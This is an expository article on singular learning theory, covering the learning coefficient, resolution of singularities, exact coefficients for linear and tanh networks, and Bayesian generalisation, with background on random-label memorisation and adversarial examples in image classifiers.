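# Singular learning theory, generalisation and adversarial vulnerability in neural networks

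## Two puzzles about trained neural networks, and what a singular model is

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 2000. It deals with models in which many parameter settings produce the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, and a small group of researchers now uses the theory to study why large networks predict well on data they were not trained on. It is much less clear whether the theory also helps to explain adversarial vulnerability, the failure of accurate networks under small deliberate changes to their inputs.

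A neural network is a function f(x, w). The input x might be the pixel values of an image, and the output a probability for each possible label. The parameters w are a list of numbers, often millions or billions of them, that training adjusts. Training aims to lower a loss, which is large when the output is far from the right answer. The training loss is the average loss over the examples in the training set. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Nobody can compute this exactly, so practitioners estimate it on a separate test set. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, computes which small change to w lowers the loss on that batch fastest, makes that change, and repeats with the next batch.

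### Networks that can memorise noise

Classical learning theory explains good performance on new data by limits on what a model can fit. If a class of functions is too limited to match arbitrary labels, a good match to real labels is evidence of a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image classifiers have any such limit. They took CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained ordinary networks on the relabelled images without changing the training settings.

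A small version of the image classifier Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network matched 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

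Architecture, optimiser and training accuracy were the same in the two CIFAR-10 runs, so none of them can account for the 76-point difference in test accuracy. Standard measures of capacity don't explain it either. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the resulting bound on test error is too loose to be informative. Random cropping of the training images together with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) raised the true-label score from 85.75% to 89.05%, which leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network.

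*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits the experiment and rules out the possibility that the effective class of functions is simpler than it looks. If the class were simple, training error on the random labels would have been high, and it was not. So among the many parameter settings that fit a training set perfectly, some generalise and others do not. Training on real data somehow finds ones that do, so any explanation has to involve the data as well as the network.

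### Small changes that break accurate networks

A network that scores well on a test set can still fail on images almost identical to those it gets right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by searching for the smallest change r to an image x that makes the network assign a given wrong label to x + r. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. The smallest change is hard to compute exactly, but a general-purpose optimiser found good approximations for every network and every image they tried.

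One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) with 1.64% test error. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black to white is 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. People were surprised by how small the changes were. The zero accuracy is partly a result of the method, which keeps searching until each image is misclassified. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Adversarial examples made for one network also fooled others. Those made for a network with layers of 200 units caused 20.3% error in the one with layers of 100, and some even fooled networks trained on entirely different images, so they are hard to explain as an accident of one training run.

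Comparing networks fairly requires a fixed limit on how much an attacker may change the input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used what has since become the most common limit, which allows each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation. They also proposed a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding the parameters fixed, and changes every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which leaves the digits readable to people, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

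Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same idea in many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the image x and repeats the update

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x_t, y)) )

where L is the loss, y the correct label and α the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. To see whether PGD misses much, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other method relying on gradients would do much better, while granting that isolated worse points might exist.

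Adversarial training defends a network by training it on attacked inputs. For each batch, PGD first perturbs every example to raise the current network's loss, and an ordinary gradient step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. Over time, training therefore lowers an estimate of the robust loss, which is the loss on the worst allowed perturbation of each input. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks.

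The best defended networks now do much better, but a wide gap remains. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In spring 2026 its leading CIFAR-10 model classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.71% when attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or eight steps of brightness out of 255. That model, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists first, was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It is still nearly six points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which scores 99.50%, and attacks make it misclassify a further fifth of the test set.

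These robust accuracies are upper bounds, since a stronger attack can only lower them. The model ranked second on RobustBench scores higher than the leader under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

### Regular and singular models

Singular learning theory treats a network as a statistical model, a family of probability distributions p(y|x, w), one for each setting of w. A classifier already outputs probabilities. For a network that predicts a number, the usual assumption is that y equals f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so −log p is half the squared error plus a constant. In both cases the ordinary training loss is the average of −log p(y|x, w) over the sample.

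The true distribution of outputs, q(y|x), is unknown. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model is from it:

K(w) = average over x and y of log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x, w) ]

with the average taken over the true distribution. K(w) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model with parameters w reproduces the truth. The population loss is K(w) plus a constant that does not depend on w, so the two have the same landscape up to a vertical shift.

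A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over parameters that describes how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. After n examples with training loss Lₙ(w), its posterior is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)). It predicts by averaging over this posterior instead of picking a single w. Parameters that fit poorly lose posterior probability exponentially fast as n grows.

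How the posterior narrows depends on how sensitive the model is to its parameters, which the Fisher information matrix I(w) measures. Its (i, j) entry is the average product of the derivatives of log p with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. A small step v in parameter space changes the predicted distribution by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about ½ vᵀ I(w) v. If this expression is zero for some direction v, the matrix has no inverse, and a small step along v leaves the predictions unchanged to leading order.

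*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive-definite. The second condition means that a small parameter change in any direction changes the distribution to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular. Most large-sample results in statistics textbooks assume regularity. Under that assumption, as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the one true parameter and narrows at the same rate in every direction.

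A network with a single neuron is enough to break both conditions. Let

f(x) = a · tanh(bx)

with two parameters, a and b. If a = 0, the output is zero for every x whatever the value of b, so an entire line of parameters computes one function. The Fisher information matrix registers this too. With Gaussian noise its entries are averages of products of the derivatives of f, and the derivative with respect to b is a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx)), which vanishes when a = 0. One row and one column of the matrix are then zero. The same happens at b = 0, where a can take any value.

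How much this matters depends on the true function. If it is 2·tanh(x), only (a, b) = (2, 1) and its mirror image (−2, −1) reproduce it, and K looks like an ordinary bowl around each of these points. If the true function is zero, every point on either axis of the parameter plane is optimal, so the optimal set is a cross. Near the origin, K(a, b) is proportional to a²b², and no bell-shaped approximation fits there.

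If we add a second neuron while the true function is still 2·tanh(x), the network has one more neuron than it needs. The spare neuron can have output weight zero and any input weight, or input weight zero and any output weight. The two neurons can also have the same input weight, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and any output weights a₁ and a₂ that add up to 2. Each option gives a line of perfect solutions, and some of these lines cross. A large network has a great many such options.

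Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are degenerate almost everywhere. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher information matrix of these networks has no inverse at any nontrivial setting of the weights. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet called this rescaling "boring" because it is present throughout the parameter space. He is interested in degeneracy that varies between solutions, because it can lead a Bayesian learner to prefer one solution over another.

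### From Watanabe's work to deep learning

Neural networks were among the models that prompted Watanabe to build the theory, when the standard neuron was still the tanh unit in the example above. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, applies methods that geometers developed to resolve crossings and cusps to the set of optimal parameters. Statisticians adopted one product of this work, a criterion for comparing models, but for years only Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan, worked on the theory itself.

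Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, came to the theory from outside the field. He told AXRP that when he first opened Watanabe's book, he thought its claims could not be true and put it away, returning to it later. Murfet, Wei and others wrote the 2020 paper as an invitation to deep learning researchers. They pointed out that it had been common knowledge for close to twenty years that neural networks are singular, but that this had had little effect on deep learning theory. Popular methods still divided by the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, even though that determinant is zero at the optimal parameters of a ReLU network.

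The theory's link to AI safety began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked Murfet what it could offer on alignment. Murfet first answered that it had no use there, but he changed his mind. In 2023 he, Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others set out a programme for tracking how structure forms in a network during training. Hoogland and van Wingerden helped found Timaeus, a research organisation that pursues this work.

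The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerated error falls. A low value means a highly degenerate solution. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes degeneracy as an advantage in Bayesian learning because it reduces the generalisation loss. This is relevant to the random-label puzzle, at least for Bayesian learners, but Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent finds.

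The learning coefficient is harder to connect to adversarial examples than to generalisation. It concerns changes to the parameters and a loss averaged over all inputs, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and looks for the worst change to one input. Yet the same parameters determine how the network responds to both kinds of change, and the robust loss also has its own landscape over those parameters. This raises the question of whether one geometric quantity can be relevant to both puzzles.

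## The learning coefficient: counting nearly optimal parameters

Parameters w are nearly optimal if K(w), the divergence of the model from the truth, is close to zero. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of all parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, weighted by the prior. Watanabe proved that, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, the learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. The theorem requires K to be analytic, which means that it equals a convergent power series near every point. This holds for tanh networks, but ReLU networks need separate treatment because the ReLU function has a kink at zero.

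If m = 1, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, express this in terms of information. Specifying a region that occupies a fraction V of the parameter space requires −log₂ V bits, so halving an already small tolerance requires about λ more bits.

In a regular model with d parameters, K looks like a bowl, and the width of the region K ≤ ε is proportional to √ε in every direction. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. Singular models have more volume near their optima. Drton and Plummer (2013) state in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* that λ lies between 0 and d/2 and m between 1 and d, as long as the prior is smooth and positive. A prior that is zero at the singular points can push λ above d/2.

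### Four small examples

Suppose each parameter lies between −1 and 1 and the prior is uniform, so that volume is just length or area.

For K = w², the condition K ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For K = w⁴, the interval is |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4 and again m = 1.

K = a²b² is the landscape of the one-neuron tanh network near the origin when the true function is zero. Let s = √ε, so the condition is |ab| ≤ s. In the quarter of the square where a and b are both positive, b can take any value if a ≤ s, which gives an area of s. If a is larger, b has to stay below s/a, and the area under that curve from a = s to a = 1 is s·log(1/s). The four quarters together give

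V(ε) = 4s + 4s·log(1/s) = 2ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε) + 4ε^(1/2)

The term with the logarithm dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

For K = a²b⁴ the condition is |a|b² ≤ s. In the positive quarter, a can take any value if b ≤ √s, which gives an area of √s. For larger b the limit on a is s/b², which adds √s − s. The total over all four quarters is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

The table gives the share of the parameter space that is within two different tolerances, with an ordinary two-dimensional bowl for comparison.

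| K | Share with K ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Share with K ≤ 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 0.0079% | 0.00000079% | 1 | 1 |
| w² | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1/2 | 2 |
| w⁴ | 10% | 1% | 1/4 | 1 |
| a²b⁴ | 19% | 2.0% | 1/4 | 1 |

Although w² and a²b² have the same λ, the second has ten times the share at the smaller tolerance, mostly because of the logarithm.

### The zeta function

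Measuring volumes directly becomes hard for more complicated K. The usual calculation instead goes through the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior. The integral is finite for positive z. For negative z the integrand is infinite wherever K = 0, and if z is negative enough the integral diverges. How soon this happens depends on how much volume lies close to K = 0. The function nevertheless extends to all other values of z except for isolated poles, points where it becomes infinite. The largest pole is at z = −λ, and its order is m.

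This matches the volume definition because, when m = 1, V(t) is proportional to t^λ, so the parameters with K between t and t + dt have volume proportional to t^(λ−1) dt. The part of the integral near K = 0 is then proportional to ∫₀¹ t^(z+λ−1) dt = 1/(z + λ), which has a pole at z = −λ. When m > 1, V also contains a logarithm, which raises the order of the pole.

The four examples now take one line each:

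- w²: ζ(z) = 2/(2z + 1), with a pole at −1/2
- w⁴: ζ(z) = 2/(4z + 1), with a pole at −1/4
- a²b²: ζ(z) = 4/(2z + 1)², with a double pole at −1/2
- a²b⁴: ζ(z) = 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)), with poles at −1/2 and −1/4, of which −1/4 is the larger

Some papers, such as Graziani's *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (2026), put K^(−z) in the integral, which reverses the signs of the poles and makes λ the smallest one.

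### Resolution of singularities

These integrals were easy because each K was a single product of powers, so the variables separated. The K of a real model is a sum of many terms that vanish together in complicated ways. In 1964 the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change of variables always removes this difficulty. Geometers call the procedure resolution of singularities. It covers the neighbourhood of an optimal parameter with patches, each with its own coordinates u₁, …, u_d, in which

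K = (nonzero factor) · u₁^k₁ · u₂^k₂ ··· u_d^k_d

The change of variables also stretches or squeezes volume by a factor called the Jacobian, which is a product of powers too, with exponents h₁, …, h_d. The zeta integral on each patch is then essentially a product of integrals ∫ u^(kz+h) du, each with a pole at z = −(h + 1)/k. So λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/k over all coordinates and patches, and the multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that reach this minimum.

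Leaving out the Jacobian can give the wrong λ. For example, substituting w = u³ into K = w² gives u⁶. The substitution has Jacobian 3u², so h = 2 and λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, which is correct. Without the Jacobian, h would be 0 and λ would come out as 1/6.

The basic step in a resolution is a blow-up, which replaces a point by the set of directions through it. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, works through an example with a mixture of two binomial distributions when the true distribution is a single binomial. The model has three parameters, but after a change of coordinates the leading terms of K are x² + y⁴, apart from positive factors that do not affect λ. Blowing up the origin substitutes y = xp in one patch and x = yq in the other. In the second patch K becomes y²(q² + y²). The factor in brackets still vanishes at q = y = 0, so that point needs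 another blow-up.

| Substitution | K | Jacobian | (h + 1)/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = xp | x²(1 + x²p⁴) | x | 1 |
| x = yq, away from q = 0 | y²(q² + y²) | y | 1 |
| x = yq, then y = qs | q⁴s²(1 + s²) | q²s | 3/4 for q, 1 for s |
| x = yq, then q = yt | y⁴(1 + t²) | y² | 3/4 |

The smallest ratio is 3/4, so λ = 3/4 with m = 1. Estimating the volume directly gives the same exponent, because x ranges over a width of about ε^(1/2) and y over about ε^(1/4), and the product of these widths is about ε^(3/4).

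### What second derivatives miss

The learning coefficient λ can distinguish between minima that have the same number of zero Hessian eigenvalues, which is a more familiar measure of degeneracy. Each zero eigenvalue corresponds to a direction without curvature. At w = 0, the second derivative is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, so each loss has one zero eigenvalue. But λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶, because w⁶ rises more slowly near w = 0.

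The Hessian does limit λ. If r of its d eigenvalues are nonzero, the r curved directions contribute exactly 1/2 each. Because K is never negative, separating off those directions leaves a remainder with no terms below fourth order, so each remaining direction contributes at most 1/4. λ therefore lies between r/2 and (d + r)/4, and Graziani uses this upper bound. For a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000, the range is 5,000 to 252,500, so the Hessian alone leaves λ very uncertain.

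Another problem with sharpness measures, such as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is that they depend on how the parameters are written down. Suppose the model is a single ReLU unit, f(x) = a·max(0, bx) with b positive, and the true function is max(0, x). Then K is proportional to (ab − 1)², and every point on the curve ab = 1 computes the true function. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of (ab − 1)² on this curve is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), even though both settings compute the same function. As Laurent Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017, rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function, so sharpness alone cannot explain why the function generalises.

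The learning coefficient is 1/2 at both points. In general, a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. This can change c in the volume formula but not λ or m. Lau and colleagues prove that the local version of λ is invariant under such changes. If the inverse isn't smooth, λ can change. For example, rewriting w as u³ and putting a new uniform prior on u changes the learning coefficient of w² from 1/2 to 1/6.

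Because of this invariance, λ does not depend on the width of a basin. K = w² and K = 10,000·w² have the same coefficient, though the second region is 100 times narrower at every tolerance. Width can even matter more than λ at a fixed tolerance. K = 10⁸·w⁴ has a lower λ than K = w², but its region is smaller at every tolerance above 10⁻⁸. The learning coefficient describes what happens as ε approaches zero, and the theorem does not specify how small ε must be before the basin with the lower λ has the larger region.

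### The global and the local coefficient

So far V(ε) has covered the whole parameter space, which gives the global learning coefficient. But a trained network is at one solution, w*, and other solutions may be more or less degenerate. Lau and colleagues therefore define the local learning coefficient, λ(w*), by counting only parameters in a small ball around w* and measuring the rise in population loss from its value at w*. The solution w* must be a local minimum of the population loss, but not necessarily the global minimum.

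As ε shrinks, the total volume concentrates near the most degenerate optimal parameters, so the global coefficient is the smallest of the local coefficients at the optimal parameters. In the example K = a²b⁴, the optimal set is the two axes. Near the point a = 0, b = 1, K behaves like a², and the local coefficient is 1/2. Near a = 1, b = 0, it behaves like b⁴, and the local coefficient is 1/4, which is also the global value.

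Both versions depend on the true distribution. Drton and Plummer use a mixture of two normal distributions with a known variance and three unknown parameters. If the true distribution has two distinct components, λ = 3/2, as in a regular model. If it is a single normal distribution, λ = 3/4. Because λ stays at 3/2 however close together the two components are, a good estimate of the true distribution does not guarantee a good value for λ. In their simulations with 50 to 100 data points, the free energy (minus the log probability that the model gives the data) grew at rates corresponding to λ = 1.49 in the first case and λ = 0.81 in the second.

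### Exact values for linear networks

A linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no activation function in between. It can compute only linear functions, but many choices of matrices have the same product, so the model is singular. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact learning coefficient for two layers in 2005. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for any number of layers.

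Let the network have N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, and let r be the rank of the true matrix, the number of independent directions in its output. The spare widths are n = N − r, h = H − r and p = M − r. If none of them is larger than the sum of the other two, Aoyagi's formula for two layers reduces to

λ = r(N + M − r)/2 + [ (n + h + p)² − 2(n² + h² + p²) + δ ]/8

where δ is 1 if n + h + p is odd and 0 if it is even, and m = 1 + δ. If the hidden layer is too wide for this condition, λ is NM/2. That is half the number of entries in the product matrix, and further hidden units do not change it.

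A network with 2 inputs, 2 hidden units and 2 outputs has eight weights, so a regular model of its size would have λ = 4. The formula gives:

| Rank of the target | First term | Second term | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (36 − 24)/8 = 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 | (9 − 6 + 1)/8 = 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

These numbers can be explained by looking at the network, which computes ABx, where B is the first weight matrix and A is the second. For a target of rank 2, B can be any invertible matrix, and B then determines A. The solutions form a four-dimensional set, K rises quadratically in the other four directions, and λ = 4/2 = 2. For a target of rank 1, the needed part of the network contributes 3/2 to λ. The rest behaves like one spare hidden unit with one spare input and one spare output, as in the a²b² example, so it adds 1/2 to λ and gives m = 2.

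When the target is zero, AB = 0 holds if A = 0 and B is any invertible matrix. This imposes four conditions, so the local coefficient there is 2. It also holds if both matrices have rank 1 and A maps B's output to zero. This imposes only three conditions, so the local coefficient is 3/2, which is also the global value. Two solutions that compute the same function can therefore have different local coefficients.

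Adding more 2×2 layers to this network does not raise λ, although each layer adds four weights. By Aoyagi's formula, λ stays at 3/2 for the zero target and at 2 for a target of rank 2. For the zero target, only the multiplicity grows, from 1 to 3 to 5. Each output bias adds 1/2 to λ. Hidden-layer biases add nothing, because changes to the output biases can compensate for them.

### Nonlinear networks

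With an activation function, exact values exist only for special cases. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, restates one of them, for a tanh network with one input, one output, H hidden units and a true function of zero. If k is the square root of H, rounded down, then

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2)

With one hidden unit, the coefficient is 1/2, which agrees with the a²b² example. With a hundred units, it is exactly 5, whereas half the number of parameters is 100. For large H, the coefficient is close to √H/2.

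The square root comes from the power series of tanh. A hidden unit contributes a·tanh(bx) = a(bx − (bx)³/3 + …). If the input weights b are all small, the higher powers are already tiny, and the output weights a only have to cancel the first few terms. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) uses this idea to bound λ for networks with one hidden layer. Each weight of a hidden unit that the target needs adds 1/2 to the bound. For the spare units, the bound counts as many terms of the power series as possible, and each term adds 1/2. The degrees of these terms can sum to at most the number of input weights, and the number of output weights also limits how many terms can be counted. With one input and one output, tanh has one term of each odd degree. If the target needs no hidden units and the network has a hundred, the bound counts exactly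 ten terms, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so λ is at most 5.

Kurumadani's bound covers a wide range of smooth activation functions, including swish, which is similar to ReLU. The bound matches the exact values for tanh networks with one input. It can be too high for networks with more inputs. For example, for a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a zero target, the bound is d²/2, while the exact value for even d is 3d²/8.

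Watanabe also extends an older bound to wide tanh networks with any number of inputs and outputs, again assuming that the true function is zero. With 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs, the network has two million weights, and λ is at most 13,737. If the input weights are fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained, the model is regular and λ is 500,000. Training both sets of weights therefore reduces λ by a factor of at least 36, even though it doubles the number of trained weights. The bound is less useful with a single output, where it is about 13,100, compared with a λ of 5,000 when the input weights are fixed.

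Much of the reduction in these cases comes from the zero target, which leaves every hidden unit spare. Graziani studies networks whose activation function is a power, such as x², and finds no such reduction when the target requires the whole network. In that case, λ is typically half the number of parameters that remain after subtracting symmetries such as rescaling. It is lower only if some small parameter change outside those symmetries has no first-order effect on the function. In the smallest case, f(x) = b(ax)^r, λ is 1/2 for every nonzero target that the network can compute and 1/(2r) for the zero target. A trained image classifier presumably falls somewhere between these extremes, but no exact result establishes where.

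### Why deep networks remain out of reach

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one is usually impractical for a model with many parameters. The only general exact algorithm for polynomials is limited to two parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) computes λ for any polynomial K(x, y) from its Newton polygon. Each term x^α·y^β gives a point (α, β), and the polygon is the smallest convex region containing these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For a²b⁴ the diagonal enters at (4, 4), so λ = 1/4, and for x² + y⁴ it enters at (4/3, 4/3), so λ = 3/4.

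The diagram gives the correct λ only in suitable coordinates. It gives λ = 1 for (x − y)², but the correct value is 1/2, which it gives when u = x − y is used as a coordinate and the polynomial becomes u². Earlier methods for finding suitable coordinates could run forever on some polynomials. Sergeant-Perthuis and his co-authors give an algorithm that identifies those cases and treats them separately, and they prove a limit on the number of steps. They apply their algorithm to polynomial networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer, and find that λ can fall as the network gets deeper.

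Nobody has a comparable method for models with many parameters. Aoyagi points out that the singularities of learning models are not isolated points and that their Newton polygons are often degenerate, so the standard shortcuts fail. Geometers have mostly studied the corresponding number over the complex numbers, where it never exceeds 1, and those results do not apply to real parameters. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi handles the kinks by dividing the inputs into regions where each unit stays on or stays off, so that the network is linear in each region. Kurumadani leaves networks with more hidden layers to future work, and Watanabe writes that the general relationship between λ and model size is unknown.

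Even a fast algorithm would need K, and nobody knows K for photographs or text. Researchers who study large networks therefore estimate the local coefficient by sampling parameters near the trained solution. They check the method on linear networks, for which the exact coefficient is known.

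## How the learning coefficient sets Bayesian generalisation error

Watanabe studied λ because it determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Two of his theorems establish this. One concerns the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the n training examples:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw

Lower is better. If w₀ is an optimal parameter, then as n grows,

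Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The other theorem concerns the prediction for a new example, averaged over the posterior. If the model can represent the truth, the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of this prediction from the truth is

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + terms that shrink faster than 1/n

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region, the prior is smooth, and K is analytic. It also assumes a condition on sampling noise called relatively finite variance. Let r be the log probability that w₀ gives to one example minus the log probability that w gives to it, so that the average of r is K(w). The condition requires the average of r² to be at most a fixed multiple of K(w), so parameters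 that are nearly optimal on average must also be nearly optimal on most individual examples.

This condition is easy to check for a network that predicts a number with Gaussian noise. If the network's output at w differs from the true output by Δ, the average of r is half the average of Δ², and the average of r² is the average of Δ² + Δ⁴/4. The condition therefore holds whenever the network's errors are bounded and the model can represent the truth.

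### Where the logarithm comes from

We first assume that the training loss equals the population loss, so each parameter has weight exp(−nK(w)) in the integral. This weight is at least 0.37 for parameters with K ≤ 1/n and falls to about 0.00005 at K = 10/n. The integral is therefore equal, up to a constant factor, to the volume V(1/n) of parameters with K ≤ 1/n.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2, so this volume is proportional to n^(−d/2), and minus its logarithm is (d/2) log n plus a constant. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses this term to penalise extra parameters. In a singular model, V(1/n) is about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), which gives the λ and m terms of the free energy formula. With a uniform prior on a single parameter, increasing the data from 10,000 to 100 million examples raises the free energy by 4.6 if K = w², but only by 2.3 if K = w⁴.

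Real training losses are noisy, and most of the difficulty in the proof comes from this noise. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes the excess training loss, summed over n examples, as

nKₙ(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · Aₙ(w)

where Aₙ(w) is random with mean zero. In the region that matters, nK is around 1 or less, so the noise is also of order 1 and affects only the bounded remainder. But at an optimal parameter Aₙ is 0/0, and near a crossing its value depends on the direction of approach. Resolution of singularities removes this problem as well. In the new coordinates √K divides the numerator exactly, and Aₙ converges to a well-behaved Gaussian process even on the optimal set.

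### From free energy to prediction error

The probability that a Bayesian learner gives to n + 1 examples is the probability it gives to the first n, multiplied by the probability it then predicts for the next. Taking logarithms and averaging shows that the expected loss on a new example is E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ]. The λ log n term in Fₙ contributes λ log(n + 1) − λ log n to this difference, which is about λ/n. This argument is incomplete because a bounded remainder could change by more than λ/n from one n to the next. Watanabe proves the result separately, from the limiting form of the posterior.

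Murfet describes λ as a measure of how hard it is to refine a parameter that is already almost right. One more example shrinks the tolerance from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). The volume of nearly optimal parameters then shrinks by a factor whose logarithm is about λ/n, which matches the expected generalisation error.

For a regular model, the theorem gives the classical value d/(2n). A singular model can have a much lower error. When the true function is zero, the tanh network with a hundred hidden units has λ = 5, so its expected error after 10,000 examples is about 0.0005, compared with 0.01 for a regular model that also has 200 parameters. A large number of parameters therefore does not in itself make a Bayesian learner predict badly, which answers one version of the puzzle about large networks.

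### Two solutions competing for the posterior

The free energy formula also applies to a small region around one solution, using the local learning coefficient λ and the training loss at that solution. A region's posterior probability is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its local free energy. A region with a higher loss can therefore be more probable than one with a lower loss if its λ is sufficiently smaller.

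Suppose solution A has λ = 10 and solution B has λ = 50, but B's loss is lower by 0.01 per example. If we ignore multiplicities and constants, B fits the data better by 0.01n, but its complexity penalty is larger by 40 log n.

| Examples n | B's advantage in fit | B's extra penalty | Region with more posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| 40,000 | 400 | 424 | A |
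| 45,000 | 450 | 429 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

The free energies of A and B are equal at about 43,000 examples. The posterior shifts abruptly from A to B around this point because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 40,000 examples, the odds are about 23 billion to one for A, and at 45,000 they are about 2 billion to one for B. Researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition and have looked for similar changes during training.

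The omitted constants can move the crossing point. If they differed by 50, for example, it would shift by about 5,500 examples. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that errors in the approximation can be very large in models with many parameters. Chance also moves the crossing point, typically by about 2,300 examples in either direction if the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples.

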